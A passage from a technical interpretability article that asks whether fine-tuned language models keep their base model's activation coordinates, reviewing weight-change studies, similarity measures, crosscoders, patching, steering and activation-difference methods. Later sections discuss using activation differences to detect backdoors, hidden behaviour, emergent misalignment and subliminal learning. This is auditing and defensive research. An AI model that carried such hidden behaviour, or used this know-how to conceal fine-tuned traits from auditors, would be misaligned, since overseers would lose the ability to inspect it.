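Since no exact law holds the coordinates in place, much depends on how large the changes are. Let F(h) be everything that one layer adds to the stream, F′(h) the same for the fine-tuned layer, and δ the activation difference h′ − h. Because attention moves information between positions, h and δ here stand for the vectors at all positions up to j. Then

new δ = old δ + [F′(h) − F(h)] + [F(h + δ) − F(h)] + a cross term

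The term F′(h) − F(h) is the effect of the changed weights on the old input. The term F(h + δ) − F(h) is the effect of the old weights on the shifted input. The cross term is the part that needs both changes at once, and for a single matrix it is easy to see why it is small:

(W + ΔW)(x + s) − Wx = ΔWx + Ws + ΔWs

If W is the number 2 and x is 10, and each changes by 1%, the three terms are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.002.

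Applying the expansion layer by layer gives the activation difference as a sum of contributions, one from each layer's changed weights. To a first approximation, later layers process each contribution with the base model's weights, which read along the base model's directions. So if the changes are small, the fine-tuned model has to keep most of its information where the base model kept it for its later layers to read it correctly.

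The effects of small weight changes can still build up with depth. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained adapters for Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 instruction-following examples and measured the length of the activation difference. With rank 4, the average length was 18 after layer 5, 61 after layer 18 and 321 after layer 38. The residual stream usually gets longer with depth too, so without the lengths of the base activations, we can't tell how much the relative difference grew. Raising the rank from 4 to 32 gave the adapter eight times as many trainable parameters but hardly changed the length of the difference, which averaged 331 after layer 38.

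### What a frozen embedding and a low-rank adapter rule out

LoRA usually leaves the embedding matrix frozen, so the activation difference is exactly zero before the first layer. This rules out an exact rotation of the whole stream, because such a rotation would have to leave every token's starting vector unchanged. When the vocabulary is much larger than the model's width, those vectors normally span the entire space, and then the only rotation that leaves them all unchanged is the identity.

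Full fine-tuning may change the embeddings, but if the embedding and unembedding are separate, the embedding rows of tokens absent from the training data receive no gradient. Weight decay may shorten these rows, but it doesn't change their direction. Fine-tuning could in principle rotate the coordinates for only the tokens in the training data, but the model would then process the other tokens incorrectly, so the rotation would no longer be a harmless change of coordinates.

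An adapter's rank also limits how many dimensions it can rotate. To apply a rotation Q to what a matrix O writes, the adapter must add QO − O = (Q − I)O. If O has full rank, an adapter of rank r can do this only when Q moves vectors in at most r dimensions. At rank 16 and width 4,096, at least 4,080 dimensions stay unchanged.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the activation difference itself has at most r dimensions. Prasanth K writes the difference as h′ − h = BAx, sometimes with a scaling factor. For one adapted matrix that writes to the stream, given the same input x in both models, this is right, and the result always lies in the space spanned by the r columns of B. But the experiment adapts the query, key, value and output matrices in all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, and the formula then stops describing the stream almost immediately:

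- Changed queries and keys alter the attention weights, so the head mixes its old value vectors in new proportions. The resulting change isn't confined to the columns of any B.
- The feed-forward block has no adapter, but it receives a shifted input and applies a nonlinear function to it.
- Every later layer adds its own adapter's contribution and also responds to the shift from the layers before it.

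BAx accounts for only one part of the expansion of F′(h) − F(h) and omits everything the old weights do with a shifted input. Prasanth K also remarks that the effective rank of the difference may be well above r, which BAx alone could never produce. A rank-16 adapter can therefore leave an activation difference between the two models with far more than 16 dimensions. The fact that the difference varies in every coordinate of the stream doesn't establish high rank, because multiples of a single vector with no zero entries also vary in every coordinate.

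### How far the weights move

Rotating the stream by 10 degrees would change each activation, and every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, by about 17% of its norm. Published measurements of weight changes are therefore evidence about rotation, even when the researchers were studying something else.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if the two stored values differed by no more than 0.00001. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% of weights were unchanged. After reinforcement learning, in which they include methods that train on pairs of better and worse answers, most were:

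| Method | Fine-tuned model | KL penalty | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | DeepSeek Math 7B | Yes | 68.5% |
| ORPO | Mistral 7B | No | 76.9% |
| PRIME | Eurus 2 7B | No | 77.0% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | Yes | 81.4% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes | 86.0% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B | No | 86.5% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | Yes | 95.2% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | Yes | 96.0% |

Mukherjee and colleagues think so few weights change mainly because these methods train on text close to what the model would already write. They conclude that the KL penalty has little effect on how many weights change, since models trained without one fall in the middle of the range. Unlike a LoRA adapter's update, which is low-rank, the average update matrix had over 99% of the maximum possible rank.

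Other researchers attribute much of the pattern to the number format. These checkpoints store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size is lost to rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) notes that typical learning rates for reinforcement learning, around 0.000003, keep most updates below that limit. A weight of 0.02 would need about 26 full-sized steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) agrees that the format makes the pattern more visible, and rejects the explanation that the untouched weights had zero gradients. It also argues that precision can't fully explain the pattern, because updates consistently affect the same parts of a given model across different runs and datasets.

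This dispute over the reason for the sparsity matters little for the question of coordinates. Rotating the whole stream by one degree would change a typical weight by about 1.7% of its size, over four times the rounding limit, and so would alter most entries of every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. If 68.5% to 96% of the entries are the same after training, a general rotation of even one degree is very unlikely in these models. A much smaller rotation, or one confined to a few dimensions, could still have taken place.

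The figures for supervised fine-tuning do not support that conclusion, because they show only that most weights changed by enough to register. Those changes could be tiny or large. Studies also disagree somewhat about where the changes fall. Mukherjee and colleagues find similar sparsity in nearly all layers, with almost no change in the normalisation gains. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning makes most of its changes in the middle layers, which many model comparisons also read. It also reports that supervised fine-tuning changes the output head considerably, so a logit lens may give different results depending on whether it uses the base model's unembedding or the fine-tuned model's.

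### Rotated weight directions

Several studies report that fine-tuning rotates the singular vectors of weight matrices, by angles that look much too large for a model that keeps its base's coordinates. A singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into pairs of singular vectors, one an input direction and the other an output direction. Each pair has a singular value that gives the strength of the connection between them. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) finds that the singular values of query, key and value matrices barely change in fine-tuning, while the singular vectors turn by 25 to 30 degrees for the strongest connections and by close to 90 degrees for the weakest. The curves for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning coincide.

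Part of this may arise because singular vectors are unstable when their singular values are close together. For example, a two-by-two matrix with 1.001 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular vectors along the axes. Replacing both zeros with 0.001 turns the vectors by 32 degrees, while the singular values change by less than 0.1%. Turns of nearly 90 degrees among the weakest connections, where singular values tend to be crowded, may therefore reflect only very small changes in the weights. The strongest connections usually have better-separated singular values, so a turn of 25 degrees there should require a substantial change in the weights. That is hard to reconcile with the small updates other researchers find in reinforcement learning.

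Even a real rotation of this kind isn't necessarily a change of coordinates. If fine-tuning had only rotated the stream by Q, the input directions of every reading matrix and the output directions of every writing matrix would have rotated by the same Q. The output directions of the reading matrices would not have changed, because they lie inside the heads and feed-forward blocks. The singular values would also be unchanged, but this doesn't help identify a rotation of the stream, because a real change in computation can leave them almost unchanged too.

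*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how far output directions turn, averaged over the attention and feed-forward matrices of each layer. Most of these matrices read from the stream, so a pure rotation of the stream would not turn their output directions. Much of the measured turn must therefore come from something else, most plausibly a change in what the layers compute.

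Experiments that undo the turning support this reading. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) finds that restoring a base model's singular vectors after supervised fine-tuning affects performance much more than restoring its singular values. With enough of the leading vectors restored, Llama and Qwen models lost much of the skill they had been trained for. In Llama, restoring certain groups of vectors also brought back abilities that the training had damaged. If the turning were only a change of coordinates, restoring the old vectors in some matrices would mismatch them with the others and would be expected to make everything worse.

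*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* instead tries to prevent the turning. During training, it adds a penalty

λ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

for each selected matrix, where W₀ is the original matrix and the columns of U and V are its 768 leading output and input directions. Unlike the ordinary loss, this penalty does hold the model to the base model's coordinates, because a rotated copy with identical outputs would have to pay it. With the penalty, the leading directions turned less, and the average activations on benchmark questions generally stayed closer to the base model's than after ordinary fine-tuning. That comparison uses a two-dimensional projection of averages, so it mostly detects a common shift and could miss a rotation. The benefit for unrelated abilities was modest. On Qwen2.5-3B, the average score on benchmarks outside the training domain fell from 47.3 to 41.1 with ordinary fine-tuning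 and to 42.8 with the penalty.

### When a concept's direction really changes

A change in what the model computes can rotate a concept's direction, just as a change of coordinates can. Suppose a base model represents harmful requests along a direction u and refusal along a perpendicular direction v. Safety training might teach the model to add half a unit of v whenever it adds a unit of u. Harmful requests would then move the stream along u + 0.5v, which is 27 degrees away from u. The directions of all other concepts may be unchanged.

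In the formula for the two models' activations, this gives M = I + 0.5vuᵀ (with u and v of length one), so M is not the identity even though the coordinates haven't changed. A probe that reads u still gives the same score, because v is at right angles to u. A probe that reads v, which used to respond only to refusal, now also responds to harmful requests. That response is correct, because the model has started to connect the two. Converting the activations back with the inverse of M would restore the probe's old behaviour and hide this effect of the training.

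The shape of M alone isn't always enough to tell which kind of change occurred. Rotating the stream together with its weights leaves every attention weight and feed-forward neuron activation unchanged, whereas safety training that makes the model refuse more often has to change some of them.

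## How closely the two models' activations agree

If a fine-tuned model stays in its base model's coordinates, paired activations from the two models should be nearly equal. This is hard to check because several common measures give near-perfect scores to models that don't share coordinates.

### What each measure can show

The simplest measure is the cosine of the angle between paired activations, which is h·h′ divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It does not depend on length, so it would still be 1 if fine-tuning had only doubled every activation.

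A few very large coordinates can push the cosine close to 1 even when the other coordinates differ greatly. For example, if the two models' activations are h = (100, 3, 4) and h′ = (100, −4, 3), the cosine of the full vectors is 10,000/10,025, or 0.9975, but the cosine of the last two coordinates alone is 0. If the first coordinate is about 100 for every input, the information about the input is in the last two, and the high cosine doesn't reflect how much they differ.

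Outliers have to be larger in wider vectors for this to happen. At width 4,096, with ordinary entries of size 1, a single coordinate of 20 makes up only 9% of the squared length. Three coordinates of 200 make up 97% of it, so two activations that agreed only in those three would have a cosine of about 0.97.

The cosine between the two models' activations can be high just because their average activations are similar, so researchers can subtract each model's average first. They can also compute the cosine between the base model's activation on one text and the fine-tuned model's activation on an unrelated text. If that is also 0.97, a cosine of 0.97 on the same text is little evidence that the models represent that text similarly.

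Unlike the cosine, the relative length of the difference, ‖h′ − h‖/‖h‖, also reflects changes in length. When h and h′ are equally long, it equals √(2 − 2cos), which is equivalent to the cosine but makes small changes easier to see. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a difference 14% as long as the activation, and a cosine of 0.96 to one 28% as long. In the outlier example, the relative difference is only 7%, so this measure needs the same precautions.

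Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how inputs relate to each other within each model. For n inputs, we subtract each model's average activation and fill an n by n table K with the dot products between the base model's activations, then do the same for the fine-tuned model to get K′. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treating each as one long list of numbers:

CKA = Σ KₐᵦK′ₐᵦ / √(Σ Kₐᵦ² · Σ K′ₐᵦ²)

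Rotations preserve dot products, so a rotated copy of a model has K′ = K and a CKA of exactly 1. A high CKA therefore can't establish that two models share coordinates, but a low CKA is evidence that they don't, because K and K′ would be nearly the same if h′ were close to h plus a constant.

The most informative check is to subtract each model's average activation, then fit a rotation and an affine map from the base model's activations to the fine-tuned model's, using one set of pairs. Their R² on another set can then be compared with that of the identity map. If the columns of X and Y hold the centred activations of the base and fine-tuned models respectively, and YXᵀ has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, then the best rotation is Q = UVᵀ.

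The measures give very different verdicts on some simple cases. The values below assume many inputs spread evenly in all directions, and the last row extends the example with the outlier:

| Fine-tuned activations, compared with the base model's | Cosine | Relative difference | CKA | R², identity | R², rotation | R², affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as long | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
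| Turned by 10 degrees | 0.985 | 17% | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| Turned by 90 degrees | 0 | 141% | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unrelated, apart from one coordinate fixed at 100 | 0.998 | 7% | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The gaps between the R² values for the identity, the rotation and the full affine map matter more than any one value. If the identity has an R² of 0.97 but a rotation reaches 1, the two models' coordinates still differ by that rotation. If the identity does about as well as the full affine map, the models share coordinates, at least for the directions that vary most. R² gives little weight to directions that vary less, so it could miss a rotation among them.

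If the affine map clearly fits best, the result is harder to interpret, because safety training that links harmful requests to refusal could produce it without any change of coordinates. A clearly better fit from the rotation would be stronger evidence of such a change, since there is no particular reason for ordinary learning to preserve every length and angle.

### How far activations move in practice

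Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned every weight of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks separately and tracked the cosine with the starting model. That starting model was the instruction-tuned release, so it was already a chat model. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school maths problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The cosines are averages over all positions in held-out examples of the same task, at three of the model's 26 layers:

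| Task | Training examples | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 400 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.971 |
| MultiNLI | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| GSM8K | 400 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| GSM8K | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| WildJailbreak | 400 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 |

As expected, drift grows with depth in every run. At layer 22, roughly three-quarters of the final drop in agreement happened within the first 400 examples. The number of examples doesn't predict drift well across tasks. Layer 22 drifted more after 50 examples of tool calling than after 2,000 examples of refusals, though Chopra measured each task on its own kind of text.

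Chopra describes these activations as largely undisturbed. That seems fair for layers 7 and 13, where the cosines correspond to differences about 4% to 13% as long as the activations themselves. But at layer 22, a cosine of 0.960 corresponds to a difference of 28%. The cosines are also uncentred, so large coordinates or a common average could hide more change.

At layer 7, a single direction accounted for between 68% and 89% of the variance in the activation difference, depending on the task. This is some evidence against a rotation of the whole stream, which would spread the difference over many directions. At layer 22, the leading direction accounted for only 17% to 33%, so the evidence is weaker there. The concentration at layer 7 might also come from a few positions with unusually long activations.

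The same models look much less alike on a different measure. Chopra passed both sets of activations through an SAE trained on the starting model and compared the coefficients. With a dictionary of 262,144 features, their cosine similarity at layer 22 was 0.557 after the MultiNLI training and about 0.71 after the maths and refusal training. Chopra takes this as evidence that the meaning of the activations changed substantially even though the raw activations stayed stable.

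Part of the drop probably comes from the measure. A feature switches on only when its input passes a threshold, and a dictionary that large is likely to contain many features with similar directions, so a small change in the activation can switch one off and a similar one on. Comparing the drop with the effect of random changes of the same length would show how much of it is specific to fine-tuning. Until someone does that, I wouldn't treat 0.557 as a better estimate of the change than 0.960, because the two numbers measure different things.

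The content of the training data can matter more than its amount. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B 10,000 invented facts, each placing a location in a country. Some locations had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others were random identifiers. During training, the researchers measured drift at layer 14, as 1 minus the cosine, on real places that the training data didn't mention.

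In every run, drift rose to about 5% within the first pass through the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then stayed near 5% when the locations were random identifiers, but climbed to about 11% when they were name-like. With a KL penalty against a frozen earlier copy of the model, drift stayed near 5% even for name-like locations. For activations of equal length, drifts of 5% and 11% correspond to differences of 32% and 47% of that length.

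This drift looks much more like interference between related facts than a change of coordinates. A rotation of the whole stream would affect real places whichever names the new facts used. A KL penalty also wouldn't prevent a pure rotation, but here it removed the extra drift. The drift came with forgetting as well, since the model's accuracy on known facts fell by 10.3 percentage points after training on the name-like locations, compared with 2.1 for the random identifiers.

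The experiment also shows that raw cosines need a baseline, because unrelated strings can start with a cosine well above zero. Before any fine-tuning, the random identifiers had an average cosine of 0.45 with real cities at the last layer, and the name-like locations had 0.71.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest comparison here of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four instruction-tuned models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and on programming. For each of seven concepts, such as refusal or power-seeking, they took the average activation on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that don't. They then divided the distance between the two averages after training by the distance before training.

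Supervised fine-tuning shortened this distance for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning largely preserved it. Supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty fell in between. For Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 with a weak penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones. Changes in the ratio correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95.

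However, a ratio of lengths can't detect a rotation. If training turned the line between the two averages by 90 degrees without changing its length, the ratio would still be 1. So the result shows that reinforcement learning kept the concepts as far apart as before, but not that it kept them in the same place.

The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is also imperfect. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate four times as high on mathematics and twice as high on programming, and it ran for more than twice as many steps. Elcock and colleagues also trained each configuration only once. Their finding still agrees with the sparse weight changes that Mukherjee and colleagues found after reinforcement learning, and with the cosines from studies of probe transfer, which were 0.9998 after reinforcement learning and 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation.

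### Crosscoders

An average cosine can't show which concepts have moved. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, can address this feature by feature. It is an SAE trained on two models at once, with a single set of coefficients and a separate set of directions for each model. For feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + e′ᵢ·h′ + bᵢ)

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + constant

h′ ≈ Σ fᵢd′ᵢ + constant

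The encoder vectors eᵢ and e′ᵢ determine when the feature is active, and the decoder vectors dᵢ and d′ᵢ determine what it adds to each reconstruction. In the original version, training minimises the squared errors of both reconstructions plus a sparsity penalty:

λ Σ fᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖d′ᵢ‖)

This loss has no term that favors dᵢ and d′ᵢ pointing the same way. If the second model were a copy of the first rotated by Q, the crosscoder could reach the same loss by setting d′ᵢ = Qdᵢ and e′ᵢ = Qeᵢ. The crosscoder therefore learns the cosine between the two decoder vectors from the activations.

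Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders with 73,728 features each on middle-layer activations from Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and conversations. They classed a feature as shared if its two decoder vectors, one per model, had similar lengths. In the crosscoder with the original penalty, 90% of the shared features had a decoder cosine above 0.9. This is very strong alignment, since two random directions at this model's width of 2,304 would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A cosine of 0.9 still allows an angle of about 26 degrees.

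This result may partly reflect how the crosscoder was initialized. Each feature started with the same weights for both models, so its decoder vectors began with a cosine of 1 and would have stayed aligned if the feature hardly trained. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that training can overcome this bias, or at least that crosscoders can detect rotations. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues generated activations for two artificial models and rotated the shared features between them. Larger rotations led to lower decoder cosines.

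The 90% figure also depends on the type of crosscoder. A second crosscoder, which enforces sparsity differently, had more shared features (62,373 instead of 53,569), but only 61% of them had a cosine above 0.9. The extra shared features can't account for the whole drop, because the number of closely aligned features also fell, from about 48,000 to 38,000. Both crosscoders describe the same two models, so neither percentage directly measures how much fine-tuning changed. Most shared features are closely aligned in both crosscoders, but a substantial minority may not be.

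Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also compared a base model similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. The decoder cosines of the shared features peaked near 1, with a broad tail that reached below zero. The features in the tail tended to respond to specific contexts, often to a single token. The researchers interpret these as the same features used differently by the two models, but they describe the whole note as preliminary. If this interpretation is right, a feature can respond to the same inputs in both models while its direction changes completely. A tool that relies on the original direction would then fail for that feature, even if it worked for most others.

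### Features that seem to belong to one model

Crosscoders also produce features with a decoder vector close to zero for one of the models. Researchers first interpreted these as concepts that fine-tuning had added or removed. In Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder with the original penalty found 3,176 features exclusive to the chat model and 1,437 exclusive to the base model. Minder and colleagues show that the penalty can create such features in two ways.

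A crosscoder's penalty can make a concept present in both models look exclusive to the chat model, an error called complete shrinkage. Suppose the concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.1 to the base model's, and let x be the contribution the crosscoder reconstructs. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit, the crosscoder minimises (1 − x)² + 0.2x for the chat model, which gives x = 0.9, and (0.1 − x)² + 0.2x for the base model, which gives x = 0. The concept's base decoder vector therefore disappears.

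In **latent decoupling**, a crosscoder represents a shared feature as two features that each appear exclusive to one model. A shared feature with coefficient α, vector d for the base model and vector d′ for the chat model has a penalty of α(‖d‖ + ‖d′‖). The crosscoder can replace it with one feature that has only d and another that has only d′. The reconstructions don't change, and the two penalties, α‖d‖ and α‖d′‖, add up to the same total, so the loss is the same either way.

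To find features affected by these problems, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. For each feature that seems exclusive to the chat model, they take its coefficients f(x) and its chat decoder vector d′ and find the multiple β that minimises

Σ ‖βf(x)d′ − y(x)‖²

Here y is either the crosscoder's reconstruction or what the other features leave unexplained. The ratio is the base model's β divided by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both. A high ratio for the unexplained part indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstruction indicates decoupling.

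Most of the features that seemed exclusive to the chat model failed this test. That is also evidence for shared coordinates, because the test uses the chat model's direction to detect the feature in the base model. If the two models used unrelated coordinates, β would be close to zero for the base model and nearly every feature would have passed.

Further evidence comes from 109 pairs of features whose decoder vectors had a cosine above 0.9. In each pair, one feature appeared exclusive to the base model and the other to the fine-tuned model. The two features started from different weights, so identical starting weights can't explain their alignment. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. For these concepts, fine-tuning seems to have kept the direction but changed when the model uses it.

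The second type of crosscoder, BatchTopK, largely avoids both problems. It has no penalty on decoder lengths, so there is no longer a penalty pushing small decoder vectors to zero. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps only the n·k strongest feature activations, with k = 100 here, and sets the rest to zero. This discourages splitting a shared feature in two, because the split would use two of the n·k activations instead of one.

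With BatchTopK, the number of features exclusive to the chat model fell from 3,176 to 134, and most of the 134 passed the test. Many have a clear interpretation, such as requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, or questions about the model's own experiences. Minder and colleagues found the same contrast between the two types of crosscoder in two Llama 3 models.

The count of 134 may be too low, because BatchTopK favours shared features. If a shared feature reduces the error by 0.6 for each model, its total benefit is 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 for one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe similar competition under the original penalty. In their models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to mix unrelated meanings, apparently because a feature useful to only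 one model has to explain more to be included.

A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one with new triggers. If the chat model starts using an existing direction where the base model never did, the crosscoder may assign it a separate feature. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) suggests considering simpler alternatives, including SAEs trained on the differences between the two models' activations.

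### Running one model on the other's activations

Even when two models' activations are similar, the later layers of one model may not be able to use activations from the other. Researchers can test this directly by copying activations from one model into the other unchanged and observing how the receiving model behaves.

Minder and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 2B up to its middle layer and passed its activations to the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones on 512 conversations. Adding the crosscoder's full estimate of the difference between the models removed 59% of the divergence over whole responses and 78% near their start.

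These percentages are weaker evidence of shared coordinates than they look. Adding the full estimated difference to the base activation gives the crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat activation plus a leftover error from the base model. This cancels most of the base activation, so the result could be good even if the two models used different coordinates.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers used the chat model's activations only at template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and kept the base model's activations everywhere else. The divergence was 0.239 nats per token over whole responses and 0.507 near the start. This worked at least as well as adding the half of the selected features most specific to the chat model, which removed about 50% of the divergence near the start. The chat model's later layers received unconverted base activations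 at every non-template position, including almost all the positions from which they predicted the response. If the two models' coordinates were badly mismatched, the divergence would probably be far larger.

Dumas and colleagues also replaced more and more of the base model's layers with the chat model's, and behaviour changed smoothly from one model's to the other's. With half of the layers replaced, the model followed instructions but kept the base model's directness. When asked who had trained it, it named OpenAI's ChatGPT in the early stages and gave the right answer, Google, only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. This observation is informal and unscored, but it contrasts with Chen and colleagues' work, where joining separately trained models required a fitted map.

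Patching can also isolate a single mechanism. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 7B and its fine-tuned versions track which object is in which box. They found that all the models used largely the same circuit of attention heads, and that those fine-tuned on arithmetic performed the task better. They then used cross-model activation patching, which copies the outputs of particular components from a fine-tuned model into the original model on the same input, to trace the improvement to components that handle the position of the correct object.

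When such a transplant works, the receiving model must be able to read the donor's output along the directions where the donor wrote it. That establishes shared coordinates only for the directions the task uses, which may not span the whole stream.

Steering vectors provide a similar test for a single direction. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery and colleagues computed each vector by subtracting the average activation on answers without a behaviour from the average on answers with it. Vectors from the Llama 2 base model also changed the chat model's behaviour. If the two models' coordinates had been unrelated, these vectors would have acted like random directions in the chat model.

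However, steering can work even if fine-tuning has changed a concept's direction considerably. If the direction had rotated by 45 degrees, adding the old vector would still produce 71% of the intended shift along the new direction, and a researcher could make up the rest by scaling the vector up. Successful steering therefore shows that the direction is roughly the same in both models, but not that it is close enough for subtracting one model's activations from the other's.

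Sometimes adding a direction changes the behavior of only one of the two models. Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied the origin of backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops and reconsiders an earlier step. They found a direction in the activations of the Llama 3.1 8B base model that caused backtracking when added to a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but not when added to the base model itself.

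Mismatched coordinates would normally produce the opposite pattern, with the vector working in the model it came from and failing in the other. More likely, both models have the direction, but only the reasoning model's later layers turn it into backtracking. So the base model can have the direction without the behaviour, and the vector's failure there doesn't show that fine-tuning created the direction.

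A vector may work only in the model it came from for at least two reasons: the other model may represent the concept along a different direction, or it may have stopped acting on the concept. Converting the vector with a realignment map and testing it again can help distinguish these. If the converted vector works, the other model represents the concept along a different direction. If it still fails, the later layers have probably changed how they use the concept, though a poorly fitted map would give the same result.

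## Subtracting base activations from fine-tuned ones

If two models share coordinates, subtracting the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's leaves only what fine-tuning changed. Researchers use the difference to work out what a model learned without seeing its training data, to look for hidden behaviour, and to monitor training. Any change of coordinates also appears in the difference and can look like something the model learned.

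### What the difference contains

Let Δ stand for the activation difference h′ − h at one layer and position. The affine relation between the two models, h′ = Mh + c + e, gives

Δ = (M − I)h + c + e

If M is a rotation, the size of the first term follows from a triangle. The vectors h and Mh are equally long, so they form two equal sides with an angle t between them. A line that halves this angle also halves the third side, and each half is sin(t/2) times as long as h. So

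‖Mh − h‖ = 2 sin(t/2) ‖h‖

This is 1.7% of the activation's length at 1 degree, 8.7% at 5 degrees, 17% at 10 degrees and 52% at 30 degrees. Here t is the angle by which the rotation M turns this particular vector, and M may leave other vectors unchanged.

The differences that researchers want to study are often no larger than those a 5-degree rotation would produce. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared the variance of the difference with that of the activations in a 32-layer model after LoRA training. The ratio was 0.64% at layer 14 and 5.33% at layer 26. If these are read as ratios of squared lengths, the differences were about 8% and 23% as long as the activations. A 5-degree rotation would produce a difference about 9% as long as the activation, which is more than the fine-tuning produced at layer 14.

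Researchers often average the difference over many inputs to remove whatever is specific to each one. With bars for averages, the result is

Δ̄ = (M − I)h̄ + c + ē

The last term is zero if M and c come from a least-squares fit to the same inputs. The first is zero for every M only if the activations average to zero, and they generally don't. Suppose a model of width two has the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) on two inputs, and fine-tuning adds (0, 0.5) to both. The average difference is correctly (0, 0.5). If fine-tuning also rotated the stream by 10 degrees, the average difference would be (−0.15, 2.24), and 1.74 of the 2.24 would come from the rotation. Averaging over more inputs wouldn't shrink this error.

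Fitting M and reporting only c doesn't fully solve the problem either, because c is the shift at an activation of zero. The model never produces that activation, so estimating c requires extrapolation. Fitting the map around the average activation instead makes the shift equal to Δ̄ again.

### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows how much a plain average can reveal. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, needs both models but none of the fine-tuning data:

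1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of pretraining text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Subtract their activations at the middle layer for each of the first five positions.
2. Average the differences at each position separately, which gives five vectors.
3. Read each vector with the logit lens and with Patchscope. The Patchscope prompt shows a few tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, and ends with a question mark. A multiple of the average difference goes in at the last position, and the model's next-token prediction shows which tokens it resembles. A language model chooses the multiple.
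4. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the vector at every position while the model answers 20 ordinary chat requests. A binary search finds the largest multiple at which a grader model still judges the answers coherent.

The researchers tested 33 models fine-tuned from seven starting models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as bad advice about baking cakes. Six had trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which also makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Another six had trained to play a game in which they hint at a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats by training on sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning.

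Depending on the kind of model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at the best of the five positions were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. Steering also produced text that closely resembled the fine-tuning data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat-loving model wrote about "cat coffee".

To test whether the results were useful, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what the fine-tuned model had learned. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. A grader that had the correct answer scored each description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad topic, and higher scores required specific details.

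| What the agent received | Prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Difference lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

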